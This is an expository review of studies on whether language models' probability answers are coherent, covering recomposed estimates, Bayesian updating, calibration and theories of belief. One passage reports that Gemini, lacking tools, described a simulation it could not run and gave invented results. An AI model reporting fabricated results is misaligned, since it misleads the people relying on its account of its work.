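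A model's overall answer can be wrong even when every detail it gives is right. One causal question describes 300 batteries, 54% of them from an older production line. Among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, 79.1% of those from the older line kept most of their capacity, compared with 38.6% of those from the newer line. The probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly is therefore 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386, or 0.605. DeepSeek gave all four numbers in this calculation correctly, but its direct answer was 0.6735. That is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, 71% of which came from the older line. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

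The opposite can happen too, because errors in the details carry over into the recomposed answer. Suppose the first of two cases has probability q, and X has probability a in the first case and b in the second. The recomposed answer is qa + (1 − q)b. If q is wrong by d, the recomposed answer is wrong by d(a − b). In the textile plant example, a model that gave the Gazette a 0.5 probability of being careful, instead of 0.258, would get a recomposed answer of 0.244 instead of 0.307. An error of 24 percentage points about the newspaper would cause an error of only 6 points about the plant.

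Recomposing the answer averages the errors in a and b. If one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel, but if both are 0.1 too high, the recomposed answer is also 0.1 too high. Whether splitting a question helps therefore depends on which details a model gets wrong, whether those errors cancel, and how accurate its direct answer was. In the tests where DeepSeek's answers were far apart, its largest errors were in the probabilities of z. Gemini's errors about z and about X given z were of similar size, and its direct answers had larger errors than either.

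### Estimates for areas and groups

Recomposed answers have done better in some other tasks. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the populations of census tracts around Chicago and, separately, of the block groups within each tract. The block-group populations must add up to the tract's population, a rule as strict as those for probabilities. For 30 tracts, the sums differed from the models' own tract estimates by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. Random variation between runs would account for at most 6.4%.

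In a larger study of 300 tracts and three models, the gap depended on the number of block groups. The sum was lower than the tract estimate in tracts with one or two block groups, and 24% to 44% higher in tracts with six or seven. Shah and colleagues attribute this to models moving uncertain estimates towards the size of an average block group. This is sensible for each area alone, but it makes the sum grow with the number of block groups, while the tract estimate stays near the size of an average tract.

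The best evidence for this explanation comes from 60 tracts that consist of a single block group. The tract and the block group are the same area, but the models gave estimates 17% to 29% lower when the question called the area a block group rather than a tract.

For all three models, adding up the block-group estimates gave a more accurate tract total than asking for the total directly. GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error fell from a factor of about 1.20 to 1.14. Asking the tract question 12 times and averaging the answers barely helped, so the improvement did not come just from using more answers. The block-group estimates contained information that the tract estimate lacked.

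When the researchers asked about a census tract and its block groups in one call, the block group estimates almost always added up to the tract estimate. But the models did this by choosing a total and dividing it, often in proportion to land area, and their block group estimates became less accurate.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found a similar advantage for detail when models estimated how human populations would answer questions. They asked for an estimate for a whole population, then for smaller and smaller groups within it, and combined the group estimates, weighted by size. The results often matched data from real people better than the direct estimates did, a pattern the researchers call the macro fallacy. They conclude that models have information about subgroups that they do not reliably use when they answer about the whole.

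That conclusion fits the census results, but Potash's results show it does not extend to every task. Shah and colleagues' block-group answers drew on separate knowledge about each place, so their errors could partly cancel. In Potash's items, every answer about z and X depends on the same few records, and a model that misreads a record may make the same mistake in several answers.

### Updating on evidence in 20 Questions

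A model can also split a judgement by piece of evidence, assessing what each piece implies before combining them. Filbry and colleagues tested this with the game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. At each stage, the model judged how compatible each candidate animal was with all the answers so far, and the researchers scaled these judgements to add up to 1 to get the model's overall distribution.

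For comparison, the researchers took the probability that the model assigned to each single answer for each animal and combined these probabilities using Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability. If all the animals start out equally likely, this means multiplying together the probabilities for each animal, then dividing by the sum of these products across all animals.

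Suppose the candidates are an otter, a seal and a dog. The answers so far are that the animal lives in water and that people do not usually keep it as a pet.

| Animal | P("lives in water") | P("not usually a pet") | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 37% |
| Seal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 62% |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |

A model that gave these probabilities for single answers but put the seal at 95% overall would be disagreeing with itself.

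Without written reasoning, the two distributions diverged widely after only a few questions in all five models tested. Reasoning substantially reduced the gap in the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues also used a second task, about invented proteins, for which they could calculate the correct distribution. In its simpler version, the reasoning models came close to that distribution, so these models could apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplied all the numbers.

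Incoherence may not explain the whole gap in 20 Questions. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the answers are independent for a given animal. If a model is unsure whether an otter counts as living in water, for example, a "yes" to that question makes a "yes" to "Is it aquatic?" more likely, so multiplying the two probabilities would count the same doubt twice. A coherent model's overall distribution could therefore differ from the product.

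Filbry and colleagues' results on reasoning seem to conflict with Potash's, but the two studies made different comparisons. Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with none, whereas every model in Potash's study reasoned to some extent. Of the seven models in that study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were the most coherent but reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When the wording of a question led a model to reason for longer, its residual was no smaller on average. Some reasoning may therefore help a great deal even if more of it adds little.

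In 20 Questions, the recomposed distribution was also more useful. When models did not reason, a program that combined their answers about single questions using Bayes' rule ended with over 30 percentage points more probability on the correct animal. The program also chose its own questions, so part of this advantage may have come from asking better ones.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found the opposite on other tasks. They too compared a model's updated probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier answers. Some ways of presenting evidence produced nearly exact agreement, while others produced updates that looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation did.

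Chen and colleagues infer that the models' detailed assumptions about the world were inaccurate. Exact calculation would carry those inaccuracies into the result. For example, a model might estimate that fever and chills are each five times as likely with flu as without it. Multiplying these factors would raise the odds of flu by a factor of 25, but fever and chills usually occur together, so the true factor is much smaller. A model that raised the odds by a factor of 8 would contradict its own estimates but be closer to the truth.

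Overall updates can also make a model's answers worse. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models' probabilities often became less accurate after they saw more evidence. So the success of rules of thumb in Chen and colleagues' tasks is no reason to trust a model's overall updates in general.

### Questions answered in steps

Many factual questions can be answered in steps, with the answer to each step becoming part of the next question. To name the First Lady at the end of the Second World War, a model can find the year the war ended, then the president at the time, then the president's wife. Because the answers are names and dates, a tester checks whether the direct and step-by-step answers match, rather than measuring a residual.

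*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a question directly with splitting it into steps, using 1,433 questions from six datasets. Nine models answered without access to documents. The researchers checked by hand that each set of steps was equivalent to the original question, so a model that got every step right would also get the final answer right. In one version the model received all the steps at once, and in another it answered each step in a separate call.

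Splitting the questions helped the smaller models considerably. On one dataset, the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 32% to 59% when it saw all the steps. For GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, splitting either raised accuracy slightly or lowered it. Answering in separate calls lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on the hardest dataset from 54% to 46%. GPT-5.1 could reason before giving a direct answer, so it may already have been working through the steps.

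A model can get a question right when asked directly but wrong when it works in steps, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro directly gave the right birth date for the artist who painted a certain book cover. In the step-by-step version, it named the wrong artist and then gave that person's date of birth. GPT-5.1 directly gave the wrong year for the start of work on the world's second-longest road tunnel, but gave the right year after it had named the tunnel.

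When only one route got a question right, neither route had a clear advantage. The step-by-step answer was the correct one in 47% of these cases for GPT-5.1 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results, like Potash's, don't support a general preference for either kind of answer.

Disagreement was still a useful warning. On four of the datasets, GPT-5.1's direct answer was wrong in 66% to 86% of the cases where the routes disagreed, compared with 14% to 46% of all questions. Agreement was weaker evidence that the answer was right, because the routes disagreed in only 32% to 63% of the cases where the direct answer was wrong on these datasets. In the rest, both routes led to the same mistake.

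Madhwal and colleagues also report that both routes were wrong in about 67% of disagreements, which would mean that most disagreements reflect missing knowledge. The true share is probably lower, because the figure appears to include questions on which both routes gave the same wrong answer. On one dataset of 298 questions, GPT-5.1's routes disagreed 19 times, but the percentages in the breakdown fit whole numbers of cases out of 47, not 19. About 47 questions were answered wrong by at least one route.

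Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested twelve models that did not reason at length, using two-step versions of questions from four datasets. On each dataset, models whose two routes agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. The study also measured how often a model's answers matched when it was asked the same question ten times. This measure tracked accuracy about as well on two datasets, but its correlation with accuracy fell to about 0.45 on the other two.

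If a model makes the same error every time it is asked a question, repeating the question won't expose the error, but splitting it into cases or steps can, because the model then has to reach the answer in a different way. Bottman and colleagues found that agreement between answers reached in different ways helped predict whether individual answers were correct, even after they accounted for the repeated answers.

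### Confidence in each claim and in a whole answer

A model can give its confidence in each claim of a long answer or in the answer as a whole. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 0.9, and if no two are ever false at once, it could be 0. The model could therefore be 70% confident in the whole answer without being incoherent.

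A model's estimate of how many of its claims are true is easier to check, because the expected number is the sum of the claims' probabilities whether or not the claims are independent. In this example the sum is 9, so an estimate of 7 would contradict the model's answers about the individual claims.

A model's confidences in the individual options of a multiple-choice question can add up to far more than 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each of four options, exactly one of which is correct, so the four confidences should total 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

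The total fell to between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented the options as a user's answers. An overall answer put together from the parts could therefore depend on whether the tester attributes those parts to the model or to someone else.

Each HoVer item is a claim X made of several sub-claims, and X is true only if all of them are. If A is the linking sub-claim, the recomposed answer is P(A) × P(X | A), because X cannot be true when A is false. On the HoVer items that stated every probability, Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.22 log-odds higher than its recomposed ones, which is consistent with Haiku being too confident in the whole claim relative to its parts. On the qualitative HoVer items, Gemini's direct answers were 0.32 lower than its recomposed ones, so Potash concludes that not all language models overestimate the whole.

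## Why the answers disagree

A model's direct and recomposed answers could disagree for several reasons, and more than one could apply to the same model. The reason matters because each would lead to a different conclusion about what the model believes, if it believes anything.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Where the belief would be |
|---|---|---|
| The model distorts coherent probabilities when it reports them | The errors follow one formula, whatever the topic | In a value behind the answers |
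| The model judges descriptions, not events | A new description of the same event changes the answer in a repeatable way | Attached to each description |
| The readout creates the errors | The errors change when the question stays the same and the readout changes | Possibly coherent, but hidden by the readout |
| Separate conversations share no record | The answers agree only when the model can see its earlier ones | Within one conversation, if anywhere |
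| The model does too little computation | The errors shrink when the model reasons for longer | In the answer it reaches after enough reasoning |

### Distorted reports of coherent probabilities

Psychologists have proposed two ways in which people with coherent opinions could give incoherent answers. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases and counting how often the event happens in them. A small sample gives extreme results (a single case can only give 0 or 1), so on this account people combine the count with a weak prior expectation. This is equivalent to adding b extra cases in which the event happened and b in which it did not.

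If the event happens in x of N sampled cases, the answer is (x + b) / (N + 2b). Now let p be the person's underlying probability for the event. On average, x equals N × p, so the average answer is:

N / (N + 2b) × p + b / (N + 2b)

With eight samples (N = 8) and a prior of strength b = 1, the formula gives 0.8p + 0.1. It turns coherent probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three faults into 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18, which add up to 1.10. This happens because the formula moves every answer towards 0.5. With two alternatives the shifts cancel and the total stays at 1, but each further alternative adds 0.1 to the total. Zhu and colleagues argue that this loss of coherence is worth accepting because the shift makes estimates from small samples more accurate, as long as the prior is roughly right.

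In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) derive the same averages from a different model. A person counts remembered episodes but misreads each one with probability d, either missing an event that happened or counting one that did not. The average answer is then p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d, or (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 0.1, this is again 0.8p + 0.1.

The two accounts differ on conditional probabilities and on how much repeated answers vary. In Costello and Watts's noise model, the variance is the same for every event, while in the Bayesian sampler, answers vary most when the probability is near 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths found the second pattern in all four of their language models but do not treat it as decisive, because a version of the noise model they describe, which also draws samples, would produce the same pattern. Many other processes could produce it too, since answers between 0 and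 1 have less room to vary near the ends of the scale.

Zhu and Griffiths still prefer the Bayesian sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be described as Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. Their derivation assumes that the model truthfully reports an underlying probability for the event, so it cannot show that such a probability exists.

If either account is right, the model's belief differs from both its direct answer and its recomposed one. In the machine-part example, suppose the underlying probabilities of the three faults are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of failure given each fault are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes the overall probability of failure 0.46. If the model reports each probability p as 0.8p + 0.1, its direct answer is 0.47 and its recomposed answer is 0.49. A tester who knew the formula could undo it and recover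 0.46. But here the recomposed answer is higher by only about 2 percentage points, whereas in the original example the direct answer was higher by 24.

The formula also implies that if two models have the same underlying probabilities, the pull should move their residuals on a given question in the same direction. But on the same set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its recomposed ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the errors come from each model's training and not from a shared rule of thumb.

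Jev's answers partly fit the formula. In Li and colleagues' test, its probabilities for single labels averaged 0.380 instead of 1/3, which implies that d is about 0.14. The formula then predicts an average of 0.62 for the complements. Jev averaged 0.624 when the question described the complement as "Y or Z" but 0.674 when it used "not X".

A fixed d of 0.14 would keep Jev's average answers between 0.14 and 0.86, yet it sometimes answered 0.01 or 0.99. If Jev were drawing only eight samples, its repeated answers to a question near 0.5 would typically differ by more than 0.1, but across all the questions they differed by 0.012 on average. Any pull towards the middle in Jev's answers is therefore consistent across repeats and varies by question.

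Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation usually added up to less than 1. Neither account can explain this, because under the formula the two probabilities always add up to 1.

### Beliefs about descriptions

Both accounts above attach probabilities to events. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A description's support is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The probability a person gives to description A as opposed to description B is the support for A divided by the sum of the support for A and the support for B.

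A more detailed description usually has more support. "The train will be late because of signals, weather or some other cause" reminds people of causes that "the train will be late" does not. This explains why probabilities for three or more alternatives tend to add up to more than 1. Suppose each of three faults has a support of 2 when named, but any two of them grouped as "some other fault" have a combined support of 3 instead of 4. Each fault then gets a probability of 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4, and the total is 1.2.

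Support theory and the noise model both allow the probabilities of three alternatives to total more than 1, and both predict a total of 1 for two. Costello and Watts count the two-alternative total in favour of their model, because it follows from random noise, while Tversky and Koehler had to assume it. The theories differ when "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event. The noise model predicts the same probability for both descriptions, while support theory predicts a higher one for "Y or Z".

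Li and colleagues found the opposite of support theory's prediction in both of their models. Jev gave "Y or Z" 0.050 less than "not X", and Qwen's first-token readout gave it 0.063 less. Jev's total for three labels was above 1, as support theory predicts, but Qwen's was below 1. The description clearly affected Jev's answers, since the 0.050 difference was about four times the typical change when the researchers repeated a question, but support theory predicted the effect poorly.

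Zhu and colleagues allow that a detailed description can lower a probability estimate. If a question about lawyers names unusual kinds, people may search for cases that are hard to remember and find fewer. This explanation does not obviously apply here, because "Y or Z" names every remaining possibility.

Filbry and colleagues give examples of models responding differently to the same rewording. They asked whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and then whether the death toll would reach four figures. With the second wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer rose from 3% to 10%, while the answers of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B fell from 20% to 10%. Each percentage is a single answer, so chance may explain some of the changes.

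Another of their pairs asks whether courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal voting and whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. The second question is not really a rewording of the first, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. A coherent model could therefore give the two questions different answers, but it should not rate striking down as more likely than blocking, as Gemini and Gemma both did.

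*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports the percentages that 19 models assigned to eleven probability words. The models put the words in the same order as people do and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but the percentages for words with opposite meanings did not add up to 100. This is not incoherent in itself, because two opposite words need not cover the whole scale. But it could lead a model to produce incoherent numbers if the model first forms a verbal judgement and then turns it into a number.

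Random errors are unlikely to explain Jev's results on the Linda problem, where it was right every time on the original version and wrong every time on an edited one. Imperatrice and colleagues also report that its confidence in the wrong answers averaged 94% to 95%, at least as high as its confidence in the right ones. Noise around a sound judgement should have produced less uniform and less confident errors.

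Potash's method separates random variation due to wording from persistent incoherence, but it does not rule out effects of how the event is described. The three wordings began differently ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that") but described the event in the same way, so a model influenced by the description would answer all three similarly. The conditional questions had only one form, which asked the model to suppose that it had learned a fact "from a completely reliable check". If that phrase affects a model's answers, the effect would count as persistent incoherence.

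If models judge descriptions, the question "How likely does the model think failure is?" has no answer until someone chooses how to describe failure. Averaging over many descriptions would give a single number, but it would depend on which descriptions the tester included.

### Errors that come from the readout

Li and colleagues' two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B erred in opposite directions on the same questions. On average, the first-token readout was too low, by 0.095 for single labels and 0.169 for negated ones. The stated numbers were too high on average, by only 0.009 for single labels and 0.046 for negated ones. At least one readout must therefore misrepresent whatever judgement lies behind them.

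Part of the problem could be that the first-token readout ignores every token except variants of "yes" and "no". Excluding cases in which those tokens had less than 0.8 of the total probability left Qwen's average error on negated questions almost unchanged. The effect was larger for "Y or Z" questions, where about 30% of the readouts fell below 0.8. The answers to "X" and "Y or Z" should sum to 1, and excluding those readouts reduced the average gap between their sum and 1 from 0.343 to 0.278.

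The remaining error seems to come from how the readout handles a statement and its negation. Often, the probability read from Qwen's first token was near 0 for "the label is X" but not near 1 for "the label is not X". Uncertainty about the label cannot explain this, because a probability near 0 already implies near certainty that the label is not X. Li and colleagues conclude that some of the incoherence comes from the readout rather than the model's underlying judgement.

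A better readout might still not reveal a coherent belief, since the stated numbers were also incoherent, though less so. The two methods also measure the model's judgement at different points. A first-token probability is available as soon as the model has read the question, whereas writing out a number takes several more steps, each with its own computation. The model might reach one judgement by the first token and another by the time it has written the number.

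The choice of readout explains little about the residuals in Potash's study, where all seven models stated every answer as a number and could reason first. Between 7% and 10% of each model's answers were at or beyond the limits Potash set near 0 and 1, but the conclusions held with other limits too. A bias in how models write numbers could still affect direct and conditional questions differently, and this study could not detect it.

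### No shared record between conversations

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in every conversation, but in a new conversation the model cannot see the probability it gave to the opposite outcome in an earlier one.

Filbry and colleagues measured how much this matters with 30 scenarios about future events. Ten were pairs of opposite outcomes, ten were pairs of descriptions meant to be equivalent, and ten were series of six thresholds, such as whether Nvidia's share price would fall below $150, below $140 and so on. Whenever a model's answers broke a rule, the researchers could construct a set of bets that the model should accept at its own odds but that would together be certain to lose money. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in another conversation, 55% to someone else winning. If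 it paid 50 cents for a bet on the first outcome and 55 cents for a bet on the second, each returning $1 if it won, it would spend $1.05 and get back $1.

When the questions came in separate conversations, bets of this kind existed in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation that links separate conversations.

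The scoring probably exaggerates the difference, because it counted any deviation, however small, as a violation. If a model had perfectly coherent opinions but each answer was equally likely to be 5 points too low, exactly right or 5 points too high, its answers to two opposite questions would add up to 100% only a third of the time. It would fail the other two-thirds of these scenarios through noise alone. But some of the actual errors were much larger. Gemini gave a 35% chance to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance to there being none. To tell noise from a lack of shared state, a tester would have to ask each question many times in separate conversations and check whether the averages were coherent.

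The improvement within a dialogue could come from the model having a settled opinion or from it doing arithmetic on the numbers it can see. The arithmetic is easy here. In the threshold scenarios, for example, the model only has to keep its answers moving in one direction.

A tester could distinguish these explanations by changing Gemini's first answer in the transcript, for example from 50% to 30%. Gemini's second answer would then stay near 50% if it came from a settled opinion, but move to 70% if it came from arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues did not try this, but two other results suggest arithmetic. When Li and colleagues sent Jev ten linked questions in one request, Jev could use the other questions but not its answers to them. Its answers differed from those it gave in separate requests by 0.0116 on average, almost exactly as much as answers differed between two identical requests.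 In the census study, models that answered about a tract and its parts together chose a total and divided it among the parts.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared separate and joint questions about conjunctions in a preregistered study. Each of 20 items described a person and asked about one activity that suited them and one that was unlikely. For example, one item described a keen hiker who listed every bird species he saw, and asked whether he belonged to a birdwatching club and whether he drove a long-haul truck.

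Jhang subtracted the probability of the unlikely activity from the probability of both activities. For a coherent model, the result cannot be above zero. The result was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate calls than in a joint call for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four differences were below the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. For Sonnet and one of the Gemini settings, the average result was already below zero in separate calls, so the joint call did not correct an average error. Jhang also warns that a joint call changes two things at once, because it shows the model that one claim includes the other and puts all the numbers in one answer.

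Models can give nearly coherent answers across separate conversations, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did in Potash's calls. Each call included the same records, so the models could work from the same evidence. Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions came with no records.

A secret choice is harder to reconstruct, because no evidence determines it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to silently choose one of ten numbers or objects and then answer another model's yes/no questions about it. After every answer, the researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask the model what it had chosen, so that the reply would not affect the game.

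The reported target changed in nearly every game. With numbers, it changed in 17% of turns for ByteDance's Seed-1.6, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With objects, it changed in 11% to 38% of turns for models without extended reasoning. The researchers set most of the models to give their most likely reply, so random sampling was not the main cause. Extended reasoning did not reliably help. In the number game, it raised the rate for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 and lowered it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only to 71%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

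GPT-4o's answers in the games never contradicted each other, even though the target it reported kept changing. A model can evidently give answers that fit the transcript without having made a fixed choice. The same could be true of probabilities that agree within one dialogue.

Luo and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its reported target stable. The rate at which it changed its reported target in the number game fell from 37% to 14%, but it still contradicted itself in every game. A model that reports its choice consistently therefore may not use that choice to guide its other answers.

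These results suggest that a model cannot be relied on to keep a judgement it has not written down. They don't show that models lack stable credences. An arbitrary choice cannot be worked out again once it is lost, but a model may be able to reach the same probability again from the same evidence.

### Too little computation

A direct answer may also be wrong because the model has not done enough computation. Filbry and colleagues' task about invented proteins supports this explanation. In one example, Gemma 4 31B correctly identified the most likely of four candidate proteins without reasoning, but gave it a probability of 0.643. With reasoning, it gave 0.967, which was correct to three decimal places.

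A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but without tools it described a simulation it could not run and reported invented results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation and answered 0.266.

More capable models also seem to adjust their probabilities more coherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five model families, larger models and those with better benchmark scores changed their probabilities more in line with Bayes' rule. The measure was the correlation between the actual changes and those expected under Bayes' rule, so a model that made every change half as large as it should be could still get a perfect score.

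If the answers disagree because the model did too little computation before its immediate answer, the answer it reaches after reasoning is more likely to be its belief. But the protein prompts contained all the information needed for the calculation, so Gemma could have first arrived at 0.967 while reasoning, rather than already believing it when it gave its quick answer.

Potash's results suggest that longer reasoning is a limited remedy. Within each model, the correlation between the residual and the amount of reasoning ranged from −0.22 for GPT-6.1 Sol to +0.25 for Haiku. These figures are hard to interpret because a difficult question can lead to both longer reasoning and a larger residual. Potash therefore also compared different wordings of the same question. Those correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and none was clearly different from zero. These results don't rule out a large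 benefit from some reasoning over none.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is the clearest case where too little computation is an unlikely explanation. It used far more reasoning than any other model in the study, yet its persistent incoherence was 0.36 log-odds on items that stated every probability and 0.19 on items that used words such as "usually". The difference between these figures is uncertain, but the 0.36 was distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek also got the battery question wrong even though it had every number it needed.

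## What theories of belief say about contradictory answers

Some answers look contradictory only because a plain "yes" or "no" leaves out how confident the speaker is. The best-known case is the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and writes in the preface that this one surely does too. The claims and the preface cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable.

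Treating beliefs as degrees of confidence, or credences, resolves most of the puzzle, because an author can coherently be confident in each claim and still doubt that all of them are true. Suppose the book makes 20 independent claims and the author gives each a probability of 0.95. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the author should be about 64% confident that the book contains a mistake.

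The conflict returns when someone converts the credences into plain beliefs, even though the credences are coherent. Suppose the author believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.9. With 20 claims, the author believes each claim but does not believe that the book contains a mistake, because the probability of a mistake is only 0.64. With 45 claims, that probability passes 0.9, and the author has 46 beliefs that cannot all be true.

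Language models can produce the same kind of conflict when a tester accepts only "yes" or "no". Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of two claims, A and B, that cannot both be true. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B", which has a probability of 0.8. Some philosophers think a rational speaker asserts only what they know, which would rule out answering this way. Others think it is fine to give the likeliest answer to each question.

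A model with coherent probabilities could still fail a test of consistency in its plain beliefs. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, counted a model as incoherent if it accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" but rejected "Blackbirds have wings". If a model gives each premise a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.4, and so could the probability of the conclusion. This explanation is more plausible for uncertain premises than for obvious facts about birds.

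It does not work at all for the machine part, because those answers are already probabilities. No single probability function gives both the direct answer of 0.70 and the six fine-grained answers, which imply 0.46. Whether one of these numbers is the model's belief depends partly on what a belief is.

### Beliefs as stored representations

Jerry Fodor defended a representational account of belief in *Psychosemantics* (1987). On this account, a person who believes that it is raining has an internal state that means "it is raining". The state counts as a belief because it combines with desires to cause actions, such as taking an umbrella, and with other beliefs to produce conclusions that mostly follow from them.

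To cover credences, the account needs a state that links the claim "the part will fail" to a degree of confidence. An answer expresses that credence only if the state helped cause the answer. But people can also work out answers they have never stored, such as that 4,306 is greater than 17. A model's answer could therefore express a state that already existed, or a conclusion the model reached only because someone asked.

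Which number is the model's belief then depends on what happened inside the model. If it represented the three faults and their risks while reading the inspection log, and produced 0.70 by a shortcut, the detailed answers are the better candidate for its belief. If it formed only a general impression that the part was in poor condition, and made up the details on request, the direct answer is the better candidate. It could also have stored both, and so have two conflicting beliefs. The seven answers are compatible with all three possibilities.

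Some evidence suggests that language models have states of the right general kind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. The researchers used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations to represent a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed too, so the model was using this information.

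In another experiment they describe, which is closer to the machine part, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. A fault in a machine is also a hidden state, so a model could represent the probabilities of the three faults similarly. But each of those networks learned an artificial process from many examples, which is very different from reading a single inspection log.

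### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

Other philosophers identify beliefs with patterns in what someone does, or is disposed to do, whatever internal mechanism produces them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a person has a belief if attributing it captures a real pattern in their behaviour and so makes that behaviour easier to predict. The pattern can have exceptions. Dennett also accepted that two different sets of beliefs could predict someone's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which set the person really has.

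One way to apply this to the machine part is to look for the coherent set of probabilities that predicts the most answers. A set that matches all six fine-grained answers predicts six of the seven answers, missing only the direct one. A set that matches the direct answer predicts at most five, because it must miss at least two fine-grained answers; changing just one cannot raise the recomposed answer to 0.70. This method therefore favors the fine-grained answers.

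But the score depends on the questions the tester chose. Suppose the tester also asked how likely the part was to survive the month, how many of ten such parts would fail, and whether failure was more likely than not. If the model's answers all fitted 0.70, the direct pattern would fit more answers, by eight to six, even though the model had not changed. A fair comparison would need a principle for deciding which behaviour counts and how much, and Dennett's account has no formula for this.

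Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account compares a person with the stereotype of someone who holds a given belief, which includes what they would say, do, feel and infer. A person has the belief if they fit all of the stereotype and lacks it if they fit none, but many people fit only part. *In-Between Believing* (2001) discusses a man who is gradually forgetting the surname of someone he knew at college. He might recall it on some occasions and not on others. At some point there may be no correct yes-or-no answer to whether he still believes this was the person's surname, and we can only describe his dispositions.

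The machine part may well be an in-between case. Someone with a credence of 0.70 in failure would typically be disposed to say 0.70 when asked and to give details that support that number. The model has only the first disposition. On Schwitzgebel's account, once we have fully described how the model would answer each question, there might be nothing further to discover about what it believes.

Schwitzgebel has also proposed a looser kind of belief for language models, which does not require conscious experience. The behavioural part of the test, as quoted by Ward and colleagues, is whether a model consistently affirms a claim, or says similar things, when asked about it directly. Taken literally, this test favours treating the direct answer as the model's belief about failure. But it also makes each fine-grained answer a belief about its own subject, so the model would have seven beliefs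 that are inconsistent as a set.

### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described how someone can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that these beliefs, which cannot all be true, belonged to separate fragments of his belief system, each consistent, which guided his behaviour in different situations. When the fragments came together, he noticed the conflict and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

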